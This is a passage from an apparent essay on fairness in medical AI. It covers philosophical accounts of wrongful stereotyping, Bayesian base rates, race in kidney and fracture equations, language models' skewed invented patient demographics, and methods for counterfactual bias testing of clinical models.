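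The evidence that models use this ability at the right times is much weaker. In the first step, five of the ten models answered that group membership mattered in every question about affirmative action, although it mattered in only half of them. With the two-step method, GPT-5.6 Luna's difference awareness on this benchmark rose from 76.8% to 89.7%, but its overall accuracy fell from 60.4% to 51.9%. Those figures imply that it got only about 14% of the equal-treatment questions right, down from about 44%. On two other benchmarks, giving the models the wrong answer to the first step made little difference to their final answers. Some of the improvement may simply come from the prompt making models more likely to distinguish between groups.

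Neither study shows how models handle a patient's race or sex in medicine. Wang and colleagues list medical reasons for different treatment among the topics they left out of their questions. But their distinction between descriptive and normative questions is useful for Denise's case. Whether Black patients have more trouble with medical text on average is a descriptive question, and a yes would not settle the normative question of whether Denise should therefore get simpler words. As a guide to such cases, Wang and colleagues suggest the philosopher John Rawls's principle that inequalities should most benefit the least advantaged. Someone could use it to defend sending Denise the plain reply, but offering a plain version to everybody would help the same people without sorting them by race. Ruth's case doesn't depend on a group difference, since the model only has to read her request.

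### When the generalisation is true

Philosophers of stereotyping ask more directly what is wrong with judging a person by a true generalisation. Puddifoot defines stereotyping as judging someone under the influence of a mental association between their group and a trait, one that is stronger than for other groups. By this definition, a stereotype can be accurate, and using one can be good medical practice.

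Puddifoot's example is a city where poor housing has caused widespread lead poisoning. A patient from a deprived area has high blood pressure, headaches and trouble concentrating, which could point to many conditions. A doctor who ignores the patient's background may never think of lead. Doctors have a duty to make reasonable efforts to get the diagnosis right, so Puddifoot argues that fairness can require them to respond to a patient's social group. She also warns that doing so can lead to mistakes. In one study she describes, doctors saw Black or white faces too briefly to notice them. After a Black face, they were quicker to recognise the names of diseases stereotypically associated with Black people. She recommends addressing the bias itself, because removing social information from patients' files would hurt the people this change was meant to protect.

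This argument does little to justify the model's simplified reply to Denise. A patient's background helps in diagnosing lead poisoning because the disease is hard to spot in other ways, but the model could find out whether Denise wants plainer language by asking her one question.

Beeghly's *What's Wrong with Stereotypes?* rejects the common view that stereotypes are wrong because they are false, partly because that view would excuse true ones. True stereotypes can still harm people, limit their opportunities, worsen inequality and express disrespect. In *Nguyen v. INS* (2001), the US Supreme Court upheld a law that made it harder for unmarried American fathers than for unmarried American mothers to pass citizenship to children born abroad. Justice Kennedy wrote that mothers do have a better chance of bonding with their children, and that this was therefore no stereotype. Beeghly agrees with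 Justice O'Connor, who objected that a stereotype may hold for most people and still be an impermissible basis for a law.

A generalisation about a group can also be true even if it is wrong about most of the group's members. Beeghly cites an account on which some generalisations are true if a trait is more common inside the group than outside it. Suppose that 30% of Black patients and 20% of white patients need the plain reply. "Black patients are more likely to need plain language" is then true, but a model that sends every Black patient the plain reply makes the wrong choice for 70% of them. If it sends every white patient the technical reply, it also makes the wrong choice for the 20% who need the plain reply.

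If falsehood doesn't explain the wrong, perhaps the failure to treat Denise as an individual does. In *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015), Benjamin Eidelson argues that treating someone as an individual means giving reasonable weight to available and relevant evidence of how she has shaped her own life, and not belittling her ability to make her own choices. This doesn't rule out using statistics. If Denise's record shows that she has taught nursing for twenty years and the model still relies on her race, it has failed to treat her as an individual. The objection is weaker if the model has no information about her education or reading. Acting on Ruth's request respects her choice.

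In *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, Beeghly argues against the stronger theory that stereotyping is wrong if and only if it fails to treat people as individuals. One reason to doubt it is that many harmless rules ignore individuality. A clinic may invite everyone over 50 for a bowel cancer test without first learning about each person, and few people would feel wronged by the invitation.

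Deborah Hellman's *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008) looks instead at what an action expresses. She argues that distinguishing between people is wrong when it demeans some of them, that is, treats them as having lower moral worth. Whether it does depends on the social setting and on who has power, and an action can demean someone without anybody intending it or the person feeling hurt. In a country with a long history of treating Black people as less intelligent, simplifying an explanation because of a patient's race plausibly demeans her, even if the statistics are right. Denise's case is difficult because nobody can see the reason from the reply itself. Ruth's reply expresses only that the model did what she asked.

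Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's account in *Born Free and Equal?* (2014) leads to nearly the opposite verdict on Denise. He argues that discrimination is wrong, when it is, because it leaves people worse off than they would have been without it. Denise understood the reply and got to hospital in time, so on our assumptions the model did nothing wrong. This verdict is less secure once we consider the many other people the model answers. Some of them may notice the pattern and stop trusting the model, or take a simpler reply as a sign that their problem is minor. These harms could be substantial across a health system even if they are invisible in a single conversation.

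Rima Basu argues in "The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs" (2019) that a belief can wrong someone before anyone acts on it. Her example is believing that a diner will tip badly because of the diner's race. Even if the belief is true and supported by statistics, the diner can reasonably object to being thought of that way. On this account, believing that Denise will struggle because she is Black would wrong her, whatever reply she then gets. Believing that Ruth wants plain language would not wrong her, because the belief is based on what she said. It isn't clear that a language model has beliefs in the relevant sense, so the account applies more easily to a doctor who picks up the assumption from an AI-written note, or to a developer who builds it into a product.

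Beeghly doubts that any one of these accounts explains every case. In *Disrespect, Harm, and Wrongful Stereotyping*, she proposes that stereotyping is wrongful when it is disrespectful or causes harm. Her 2025 book describes many wrongs that often occur together. Puddifoot (2026), in a review of that book, finds the approach compelling but worries that it can't settle disputes. If two people disagree about whether Denise's reply is disrespectful, the approach gives them no method for deciding who is right. The criticism is fair, but the accounts with a single test seem to avoid the problem only by ignoring some of what people object to.

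### Four working questions

The accounts disagree most about Denise. The table assumes, as before, that the generalisation is accurate and that she comes to no harm.

| Account | Verdict on Denise's reply | What could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Like treatment (Dwork and colleagues) | Unfair if race is irrelevant to how to explain the problem | An agreed measure on which race is relevant |
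| Counterfactual fairness (Kusner and colleagues) | Unfair | A variant that permits this effect of race |
| Stereotypes are wrong because false | No objection | Evidence that the generalisation is false |
| Treating people as individuals (Eidelson) | Wrong if the model ignored evidence about her | No such evidence was available |
| Demeaning treatment (Hellman) | Probably wrong | A society where the simpler reply carries no suggestion of lower worth |
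| Harm (Lippert-Rasmussen) | Not wrong | Loss of trust, time or information |
| Wronging by belief (Basu) | Wrong if someone holds the belief about her | Nobody holds it |

Ruth's reply causes much less disagreement. Of the accounts discussed here, only strict counterfactual fairness could count it as unfair, and only if her race influenced her request.

A reviewer has to approve or reject a medical AI product even while philosophers disagree about when different treatment is unfair. The reviewer can use four questions to identify the facts that most of these arguments depend on.

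The first question is whether there is a medical reason for the difference. The reason has to connect the patient's characteristic to the disease, test or treatment, and it has to justify the particular change in the answer. The higher rate of heart disease among men of 52 might justify putting angina higher on a man's list of possible causes, but it doesn't justify leaving the danger signs out of a woman's reply. Race alone is hardly ever a medical reason for simpler wording. How good the evidence must be, including for race in clinical equations, is a separate problem. Puddifoot thinks that a good medical reason can make different treatment a duty, while strict counterfactual fairness makes no exception for medical reasons.

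Even a sound generalisation should give way to better evidence, so the reviewer also needs to know whether facts about the individual can override it. The reviewer can easily test this by adding a sentence to Denise's message saying that she teaches nursing and checking whether the reply becomes more technical. If it doesn't, the model is applying the generalisation to her whatever she says about herself. Eidelson's objection becomes much weaker if the model does adjust, but Basu's remains, since Denise has had to disprove an assumption that other patients never faced.

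The next step is to establish who an error would harm. A nurse who gets an unnecessarily simple but complete reply loses a few seconds and may be annoyed. A woman could die if the model wrongly assumes that she is anxious. The people harmed are usually those whom the generalisation doesn't fit, and they may belong to a group that already gets worse care. For Lippert-Rasmussen, this question is close to decisive. Hellman would still object to some differences that do the patient no harm, so a difference that does little harm isn't necessarily fair on every account.

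The last question is whether the patient chose the different treatment, as Ruth did and Denise didn't. A preference that a model infers from a name, a dialect or a postcode is a guess, even when it turns out to be right. A choice also covers only what the patient asked for. When Ruth asked for simple language, she agreed to shorter words and perhaps less detail about how the heart works, but not to losing the instruction about calling an ambulance.

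Requests about content are the hardest. Suppose Ruth writes, "Keep it simple, and please don't tell me anything frightening." A model can follow most of that by choosing calm words. If she insists that she doesn't want to hear the warning signs, Eidelson's concern for her choices is a reason to leave them out, but Lippert-Rasmussen's concern with harm is a reason to include them. The case for including them is strong when chest tightness is new, because she may need them within the hour.

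## Deciding when a personal characteristic is medical evidence

A medical reason for giving two patients different diagnoses, urgencies or treatments is usually a claim that a characteristic of one patient changes the probability of a disease or the effect of a treatment. That claim's strength depends partly on whether the characteristic itself affects the body or is only correlated with something that does.

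### Direct facts and stand-ins

Pregnancy changes which drugs are safe. Age, the organs a person has and known gene variants also directly affect how the body works. A transgender man who still has his ovaries can have a twisted ovary, but a woman who has had both ovaries removed can't. The "F" or "M" in a medical record is therefore often a proxy, usually a good one, for facts about organs and hormones.

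Race is a much looser stand-in. It may point to ancestry, since some gene variants are more common in some populations, or to exposures such as polluted air. It may also point to poor access to care, which delays diagnosis. These vary widely among people of the same race and call for different responses. A gene variant might change the choice of drug, but a patient with poor access to care needs help getting an appointment.

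A personal characteristic such as race can be useful as a stand-in for a medical fact that no one has measured yet. Sickle cell disease is more common among people with recent African ancestry, so a patient's race can reasonably raise a doctor's suspicion of it. Once a blood test has shown whether the patient has the disease, race adds nothing to that diagnosis.

Using a group's rate alongside a patient's own risk factors can also count the same fact twice. Suppose a disease is more common in one group only because more of its members smoke. If a patient from that group has never smoked, the group's rate overstates her risk. The right base rate is the one for people who share all her known characteristics, which may be very different from her group's overall rate.

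### How a base rate changes a decision

Bayes' rule is the formula for combining a base rate with new evidence. It is simplest in odds, meaning the probability that a patient has the disease divided by the probability that she doesn't:

$$\frac{P(D \mid F)}{1 - P(D \mid F)} = \frac{P(D)}{1 - P(D)} \times \frac{P(F \mid D)}{P(F \mid \text{not } D)}$$

Here $D$ is the disease and $F$ is a finding, such as a rash. $P(D)$ is the base rate, and $P(D \mid F)$ is the probability of disease given the finding. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which compares how common the finding is among people with and without the disease. If 80% of people with the disease and 8% of people without it have the rash, the likelihood ratio is 10.

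Suppose two patients have the same rash, but the base rate is 1% for the first and 4% for the second. (All these numbers are invented.) The first patient's odds rise tenfold, from 1/99 to 10/99, a probability of about 9%. The second patient's odds also rise tenfold, from 4/96 to 40/96, a probability of about 29%.

Whether that difference should affect their care depends on the threshold for testing, which is the probability of disease above which the expected benefit of testing exceeds its expected cost. If finding a case is worth $B$ and a needless test costs $C$, the threshold is $C/(B + C)$. A 5% threshold means that finding a case is worth 19 times what a needless test costs, and a 15% threshold means it is worth about six times as much.

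| Base rate the model uses | Probability after the finding | Test if the threshold is 5%? | Test if the threshold is 15%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (correct for the first patient) | 9% | Yes | No |
| 4% (correct for the second patient) | 29% | Yes | Yes |
| 40% (exaggerated for the second patient) | 87% | Yes | Yes |

At a threshold of 5%, both patients should get the test. A model that recommended it only for the second would be wrong, even though their base rates do differ. At 15%, only the second should get it, and the different treatment has a sound medical reason.

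The same reasoning explains why the 52-year-old man and woman with chest tightness should both be told to get emergency assessment today, even though their base rates of heart attack differ. Missing a heart attack is so much worse than an unnecessary trip to hospital that the threshold for emergency assessment is low, and both patients are probably above it.

With the exaggerated base rate in the last row of the table, the patient still gets the test at either threshold, but the decisions that follow can be harmful. A doctor who reads "87%" may treat the disease without waiting for the test, or stop looking for anything else, when about seven in ten patients like this one have some other condition. A model that ties a disease too closely to one group may also underestimate the risk in everyone else. If it gave the first patient a base rate of 0.1% instead of 1%, her probability of having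 the disease after the finding would be only 1%, and she would not get the test even at the lower threshold.

Good evidence about the individual makes the base rate much less important. If both patients test positive and the test has a likelihood ratio of 100, their probabilities rise to 91% and 98%, and most doctors would then treat them alike.

### Race in the kidney equation

Doctors' longest-running argument about race as medical evidence concerns estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a measure of how well the kidneys filter blood. Filtration is difficult to measure directly, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle. High creatinine can result from failing kidneys or from large muscles.

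*A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, 2026) describes how race entered the estimate of kidney function. The first widely used equation, published in 1999, raised the result by 21% for every Black patient. Its developers reasoned that Black people have more muscle on average, which Obayemi and colleagues call a misconception without evidence. A new equation in 2009 lowered the increase to 16%. Both equations used race in place of a muscle measurement, so a frail Black patient got the same percentage increase as a Black athlete.

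The increase mattered most near cut-offs. In the United States, a patient can generally start building up waiting time for a donor kidney when dialysis begins or when eGFR falls to 20. Suppose two patients, one white and one Black, are not yet on dialysis and have the same age, sex and creatinine level. If the 2009 equation gives the white patient an eGFR of 18, it gives the Black patient 18 × 1.16, or about 21, so only the white patient can start building up waiting time.

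In 2021, a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new equation refitted without race. The National Kidney Foundation's *Removing Race from Diagnosing Kidney Disease and Addressing Health Inequities* reports that the decision was unanimous and followed ten months of research and debate. The US transplant network began requiring race-free estimates in July 2022. From January 2023, it also required transplant centres to recalculate the waiting time of Black patients already on their lists.

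Obayemi and colleagues examined the results at one large Chicago centre, where 274 Black patients were candidates for a correction to their waiting time. Of these, 109 regained time (mean 2.7 years, median 1.7), and 27 of them had received a kidney by July 2024. Another 104 got no correction because the centre couldn't find old laboratory results to show they qualified. The correction was large for those who received it, but one centre's figures may not be typical.

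A lower estimate of kidney function brings a transplant closer, but it doesn't always help the patient, because it can also lead a doctor to reduce a drug dose or withhold the drug. *Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions* (Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani, 2022) cites evidence that an earlier move to race-adjusted estimates had given more Black patients access to metformin, a diabetes drug that doctors avoid when the kidneys are weak. It also cites warnings that dropping the adjustment could lead hospitals to turn away more Black kidney donors and give some Black patients less chemotherapy. The new equation was refitted, so it also changed results for other patients. Medical Xpress (2022) describes an analysis which found that about 1.47 million non-Black adults might no longer need adjusted doses of certain medicines.

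*Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, a systematic review, describes two studies that reached different conclusions about how removing race affected accuracy. One found that the refitted equation placed patients in the correct stage of kidney disease about as often as before, though a modest bias remained. The other found that leaving race out of creatinine equations made them more biased and less accurate. But in equations that use cystatin C, another substance in the blood, race was not associated with accuracy. The task force recommended wider use of cystatin C, a better measurement that can replace race as a stand-in.

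Part of the difficulty is that doctors use the same eGFR number to decide a patient's place in the transplant queue and to set her drug doses. *Predictably unequal* separates predictions that rank people for something they all want, such as a donor organ, from predictions that help one patient choose the best care, such as whether to take a statin. Using race to move someone down a queue raises different ethical problems from using it to choose her treatment. An adjustment to eGFR that improves a patient's doses could still delay her transplant.

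Medicine has continued to move away from race adjustment. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of specialties and institutions have dropped race-based tools. In June 2026, a coalition of US pharmacy organisations and the National Kidney Foundation (2026) urged hospitals to use the race-free equation for decisions about medicines as well. *From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026) reports that adoption is still uneven.

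There is a similar dispute in another specialty over the US FRAX calculator, which estimates the risk of a broken bone. Manski and colleagues note that it has separate versions for Black, white, Hispanic and Asian patients. For otherwise identical people, it gives the Black patient a lower risk. Critics fear that this leaves Black patients without treatment for osteoporosis (weak bones). Defenders reply that Black patients who need treatment are already less likely to get it, and that accurate risk estimates revealed this gap. Both could be right, since an accurate calculator doesn't ensure that doctors act on its results.

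### The arguments for using race and for leaving it out

Manski and colleagues make the most general case for keeping race in clinical predictions. Their argument is mathematical and uses no patient data. They imagine a clinician who wants only to choose the treatment with the best expected result for the patient, given everything the clinician knows. If race changes the probability of illness at all, a clinician who ignores it will sometimes choose worse and will never choose better.

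For example, suppose the two patients with the rash come from groups of the same size, and the clinician can't tell which group a patient belongs to. Of 20,000 people, 10,000 from each group, 400 have both the disease and the rash, and 1,560 have the rash without the disease. The clinician would therefore give every patient with the rash about a 20% probability of having the disease (400/1,960).

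If the group is hidden and the threshold for testing is 15%, the clinician would test everyone, including patients from the first group, whose true probability of 9% is too low to justify the test. If the threshold is 25%, the clinician would test nobody, and patients from the second group would miss a test they should have. Hiding the group changes nothing if the threshold is 5% or 50%. On these assumptions, people in both groups do at least as well when the clinician knows the group.

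Manski and colleagues apply this reasoning to any characteristic that helps predict illness, whether or not it causes the illness. They recognise that racism and poverty make some groups sicker. They think society should address those causes before people become ill, but that a clinician with a sick patient should still use the best available prediction. They ask opponents to explain why doctors may use other characteristics but not race, and why the benefit of leaving race out would outweigh the harm to patients' care.

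One answer is that the calculation omits harm beyond the single consultation it models. The EDU Ledger's *A new paper defends the use of race in medicine* reports that two critics, Jones and Cerdeña, think using race in medicine legitimizes the idea that race is real and encourages its use elsewhere in society. Hernandez-Boussard, Siddique and colleagues (2023) argue in *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* that algorithms which used race as a proxy for biology have led to inappropriate and harmful treatment. They want doctors to consider the social conditions that go with race, including racism, rather than ignore race.

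The two sides are closer than they first appear. Manski told The EDU Ledger that better measures of people's environments and genes would improve predictions, and he and Mullahy regard the use of race as temporary. The two sides still disagree about what doctors should do until those measures exist.

The mathematical argument also assumes that the probabilities are correct. Real models estimate them from limited data, so adding race can make some predictions worse. In *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023) tested this with the records of 4,230 patients in southern California who had undergone bowel cancer surgery. They built models to predict whether the cancer would return within three years, and classed a patient as high-risk if the predicted risk was 5% or more. They chose a low threshold because missing a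 recurrence is much worse than an unnecessary check.

The table compares their model without race to one that included race and let its effect vary with cancer stage. Net benefit counts the recurrences a model finds, minus a penalty for false alarms, as a percentage of the best possible score.

| Group | Missed recurrences, without race | Missed recurrences, with race | Net benefit, without race | Net benefit, with race |
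|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 7.9% | 62.7% | 60.4% |
| Black | 8.3% | 7.0% | 72.5% | 70.9% |
| Hispanic | 12.0% | 9.2% | 65.2% | 66.2% |
| Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 10.0% | 1.6% | 65.7% | 67.5% |

Without race, the model missed a larger share of recurrences in every minority group than among white patients. Adding race reduced the misses in all three minority groups, so removing it from such a model could leave more of these patients without the follow-up they need. But adding race also produced more false alarms in those groups. Net benefit rose for Hispanic and Asian patients and fell for Black and white patients. The numbers are also small; the drop in the miss rate for Black patients, from 8.3% to 7.0%, amounts to about one person.

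Khor and colleagues also built a separate model for each group. This nearly eliminated the gap in missed recurrences, with rates between 8.3% and 9.5% in all four groups. The rate for Black patients was the same as in the model without race, but the rate for white patients rose from 3.1% to 8.4%. Most of the gap therefore closed because more recurrences were missed in white patients, an effect known as levelling down.

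Including race in a model can improve its accuracy without changing many decisions. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, in *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, found that it made predictions of diabetes substantially more accurate, but that the gains for patients were surprisingly modest. As in the rash example, one reason may be that more accurate probabilities help only when they move a patient across the decision threshold, and a patient just on the wrong side of it loses little from the mistake.

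A patient's race is sometimes evidence about the quality of their medical record rather than about their body. If doctors record family histories less completely for Black patients, then "no family history of bowel cancer" is less reassuring in a Black patient's record. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* makes this argument using a screening model that can weight family history differently for Black patients. Taking better family histories would address the problem more directly, but a model can only use the records available.

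### Checking that each group gains

The mixed results suggest testing each use of a characteristic separately. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, propose a minimum standard: a group that gives personal information should get more accurate predictions in return, or at least no worse ones. For every group $g$ and every other group $g'$, they require

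$$R_g(h_0) - R_g(h_g) \ge 0 \quad \text{and} \quad R_g(h_{g'}) - R_g(h_g) \ge 0$$

$R_g$ is the error rate for people in group $g$. The model $h_0$ doesn't use group information, $h_g$ uses their true group, and $h_{g'}$ treats them as members of another group. People in the group must do at least as well by giving their true group as by withholding it (the first condition) or lying about it (the second).

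A model can fail this test even if its average accuracy improves. Suriyakumar and colleagues trained one to screen 1,152 people for sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing stops during sleep. Adding age and sex cut the overall error rate from 20.4% to 19.4%, and the rate for women under 30 fell from 38.1% to 26.8%. But the rate rose from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60 and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30, so those two groups would have had fewer errors if they had withheld their age and sex.

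An invented example from the same paper shows how this happens. All 25 young men and all 25 old women have a disease, while none of the 24 young women or 27 old men do. A model without age or sex predicts that everyone is healthy and makes 50 errors. A model that adds a fixed amount of risk for being young and another for being female makes only 24 errors, but it wrongly predicts disease in all 24 young women. Being young and being female each raise the predicted risk, and the model cannot lower it for people who are both.

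Suriyakumar and colleagues then tested the most common type of clinical model on six medical datasets. In four of them, at least one group had a significantly higher error rate because the model used that group's information. In a separate study of 2,066 patients with severe kidney injury, adding sex and race to a model that predicted death lowered the overall error rate by 1.4 percentage points but raised it by 2.7 points for Black men and 1.9 points for men who were neither Black nor white.

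A model can pass the test and still be inaccurate. The kidney-injury model became 3.5 points more accurate for Black women but was still wrong about 55.5% of them. A model trained only on Black women's data would have reduced that error rate by a further 33.1 points. Small groups are also hard to assess, because a few patients can reverse the result.

The test works for a chatbot too. A tester can take vignettes with known correct answers and run each one with the patient's true race, with no race and with a false one. If the answers for Black women are more accurate when the prompt doesn't mention race, the system has no medical reason to use their race. The tester still needs to know each patient's race to make the comparison. Suriyakumar and colleagues therefore recommend telling patients when such data is collected to check a model and not to personalise its predictions.

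### How language models handle base rates

Researchers can test whether a language model exaggerates base rates by asking it to invent many patients with a given disease, then comparing them with real patients.

In a 2024 study, Zack and colleagues asked GPT-4 for cases of 18 conditions and compared the patients' race and sex with US figures. For 12 of the 18, the share of at least one racial group was wrong by more than 20 percentage points. GPT-4 especially overrepresented Black patients in conditions stereotypically associated with them, such as sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs.

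Docking, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, repeated the test with o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which write out their reasoning before answering. The researchers generated 36,000 cases and told both models that the patients should come from the US population. The table compares the results with those for GPT-4.

| Measure | GPT-4 | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
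|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions with a racial group's share wrong by over 20 points | 12 of 18 | 14 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Conditions with the sexes' shares wrong by over 20 points | 12 of 18 | 10 of 18 | 12 of 18 |
| Median overrepresentation of Black patients | 15 points | 44 points | 31 points |

Reasoning didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse. Docking and colleagues read 20 of DeepSeek-R1's chains of reasoning and found that the model justified its choice of patient with phrases such as "more prevalent in", but never with a figure. The models also consistently overrepresented whichever sex has the condition more often. Both models date from early 2025, so newer ones need to be tested separately.

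These figures describe the demographic makeup of patients with a disease, whereas a diagnosis depends on how likely the disease is in a particular patient. Bayes' rule connects the two. Suppose Black patients make up 40% of real cases of a disease but 60% of a model's invented ones. The odds that a patient with the disease is Black rise from 40/60 to 60/40, so the invented cases overstate how common the disease is among Black people, relative to everyone else, by a factor of 2.25. A 44-point error, from 30% to 74%, would overstate it by a factor of more than six.

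It is less certain whether a model uses the same exaggerated rates when it diagnoses somebody. Docking and colleagues suggest that models may be producing typical textbook patients rather than a representative sample. A person asked to describe a patient with sarcoidosis might also choose a Black woman every time without believing that all sarcoidosis patients are Black women. Even so, the invented cases could mislead medical students who learn from them.

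The errors don't always match the stereotype of a disease. In *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) asked three Chinese models to invent cases of high blood pressure, diabetes and hepatitis B, and compared them with national surveys. Men made up 79.2% of Ernie's invented patients with high blood pressure, but 42.4% of real ones. Ethnic minorities made up 20.2% of Qwen's invented diabetes cases and none of Baichuan's, compared with 7.5% of people with diabetes in China. A model can therefore exaggerate a group's risk or leave the group out, and only a test of that model would reveal it.

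### When advice ignores the patient's own history

A study of real conversations suggests that hiding personal facts from medical AI to avoid exaggerated base rates could be dangerous. In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Of the 202,590 conversations, they found that 15,555 were about health.

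Another AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated how likely each answer was to cause harm, how serious the harm could be and how well the answer guarded against it. It then gave an overall safety score from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). Each conversation received the score of its least safe answer, and Roy Chowdhury and Garimella classed scores of 3 or below as high-risk. The method comes from *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Vasu and colleagues, 2025), which applied it to invented users. On that paper's scale, generic advice that overlooks a user's particular constraints is moderately likely to cause harm.

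For 5,657 of the conversations, the user had revealed lasting facts relevant to health in earlier conversations, such as an illness, a medicine or a family problem. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had a model compile these facts into a profile, and the judge then scored the same answers again with the profile in view. The share of conversations rated high-risk rose from 29.3% to 44.9%. Of those rated low-risk without the profile, 25.8% were rated high-risk with it. The opposite change was much rarer, affecting between 5.6% and 9.9% of the conversations first rated high-risk, depending on the country.

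Fitness advice changed most, with the high-risk share rising by 26 to 30 percentage points in each country. One user in India asked about toning muscles, and ChatGPT recommended heavy weight training. The judge rated the answer 6 out of 7 without information about the user, but 1 when given the user's history of surgery on the small intestine, because heavy lifting could cause a hernia or internal tearing. In another conversation, ChatGPT gave a pregnant user specific doses of medicines without advising her to check with a doctor or other provider.

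The size of the increase is uncertain because no clinician rated the answers. The second set of instructions told the judge to look for the user's vulnerabilities and let it take off a point for very vulnerable users, which could have lowered the scores by itself. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella reply that the separate ratings for likelihood, severity and safeguards also got worse, although their scales hadn't changed. This supports their finding, but the judge gave those ratings after the same search for vulnerabilities. The profiles also include facts from old conversations that ChatGPT may not have had available when it answered, so it may sometimes have lacked the user's history rather than disregarded it. Still, the surgery and pregnancy examples are convincing without any score, since any doctor would want to know these facts before giving the same advice.

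Most of the facts in these examples are directly about an individual, such as an operation, a pregnancy or an ulcer. In the cases they examined, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that ChatGPT often used information about a person to adapt the tone and content of its answer without adding the warnings or referral the person needed.

Failing to use such facts can also create differences between groups. Without the profiles, age had little connection with how risky the answers seemed. With them, conversations with users aged 36 or over were 1.46 times as likely to become high-risk as those with users aged 18 to 25, after adjusting for the topic and the original score. Older users had told ChatGPT about more illnesses and medicines, so advice that would have been safe for a healthy 20-year-old was more likely to be wrong for them. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella don't think ChatGPT treated older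 people differently.

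## Testing whether stated identity changes clinical judgement

Changing a patient characteristic that has no medical bearing on a case should not change the diagnosis, urgency or treatment. Counterfactual tests of this have produced widely different results. In one study, identity labels changed a fifth of the answers, while in another, none of 1,386 comparisons was significant after statistical correction. The weight each result deserves depends on how the researchers built their cases and counted the changes.

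### Building the cases

The tester starts with cases where the characteristic is medically irrelevant. A broken thigh bone hurts a Black man and a white man alike, so race should not affect the choice of painkiller. Whether a characteristic is relevant depends on the judgement being tested as well as the disease. The 52-year-old's chest tightness is a good case for testing whether sex changes the urgency of the advice, but a poor one for testing whether it changes the order of possible diagnoses, because base rates differ between the sexes. A clinician should confirm each choice of case and judgement before the test begins.

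The cases also have to be ones where the model's answer could vary. If a model sends every stroke patient to hospital, stroke cases can't show whether it takes women's symptoms less seriously. Young and Matthews had a similar problem in a pilot for their pain audit. Their first cases included the patient's own pain rating, such as "9/10", and the models copied it in 61% to 100% of responses. Because a copied rating can't show bias, they described behaviour instead in the final cases, such as pacing the room and grimacing.

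The tester then changes only the label. Both versions should state the characteristic, since comparing "a Black woman" with "a woman" mixes the effect of being Black with the effect of mentioning race at all. An empty field can also affect the answer. In *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, Saravi, Winkler and colleagues (2026) had three models assess 705 dental X-rays. Some models' answers changed when the prompt listed sex and race as "Not stated" instead of leaving those lines out.

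Names need more care than labels because a name also suggests age, class and region. Young and Matthews used two names for each combination of race and sex in their own cases. In one model, Gemma 3 12B, an apparent tendency to rate white men's pain slightly lower than other groups' came almost entirely from one name, Greg Baker. On a ten-point scale, the other groups' ratings were 0.13 points higher than Baker's but only 0.01 points higher than those of the second white man, Todd Walsh. A tester who used only Baker's name for white men could have mistaken the effect of that name for a bias against the whole group.

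### Measuring the noise floor

The tester has to run each version several times to measure the noise floor, which here means how often two runs of the same prompt give different answers. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured it for clinical agents, systems that take several steps, such as ordering a test and then choosing a drug. One agent's floor was 8.7% overall, but it ranged from 2.2% for decisions about moving a patient to intensive care to 17.9% for caution about controlled drugs. Across five other models, the overall floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. Testers therefore need to measure the floor separately for each model and each type of decision.

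The floor also has to be measured under the same conditions as the comparison. Many programs let the tester fix the seed, a number that determines the random choices a model makes while writing. When Young and Matthews reran identical prompts with a new seed, Gemma 3 12B changed its answer about strong opioids in 17.9% of pairs. When they changed both the seed and the patient's identity, the rate was 19.3%, so identity can explain very little of the change. When they changed the identity but kept the seed, the rate was only 5.7%. Comparing that figure with 17.9% would wrongly suggest that a new identity makes the model more consistent, because only the 17.9% includes the effect of a new seed.

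### Counting changes and their direction

Suppose a tester gives a model 1,000 cases, describing the patient in each once as white and once as Black, and the model recommends either emergency care or an ordinary appointment. (All numbers here are invented.) The recommendation differs between the two versions in 120 cases, or 12%. When the tester reruns identical prompts, the recommendation differs in 9%.

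On those figures, the tester would expect about 90 of the 120 changes even if race made no difference. If the floor also comes from 1,000 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the three-point excess is roughly 0.3 to 5.7 percentage points. That is modest evidence that the label affects the model's answers. It doesn't show who gains or loses, which depends on how many of the 120 changes favour each group.

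| Result | More urgent for the Black patient | Less urgent for the Black patient | McNemar's statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Lopsided | 90 | 30 | 30 |

McNemar's test is a standard way to compare paired yes-or-no answers. It uses only the pairs that changed:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b - c)^2}{b + c}$$

Here $b$ is the number of changes in one direction and $c$ the number in the other. The formula doesn't use the 880 unchanged cases. If race has no effect, each change is equally likely to go in either direction, so $b$ and $c$ should be close. A value above 3.84 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. The lopsided result gives 60²/120 = 30, which would arise by chance less than once in ten million tests. In that result, the model recommended emergency care for 60 more of the Black patients, a shift of six percentage points.

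Even if neither group gets more urgent advice overall, the tester should check each type of case separately. A model could rate chest pain as more urgent in Black patients and abdominal pain as less urgent, and the two errors would cancel out.

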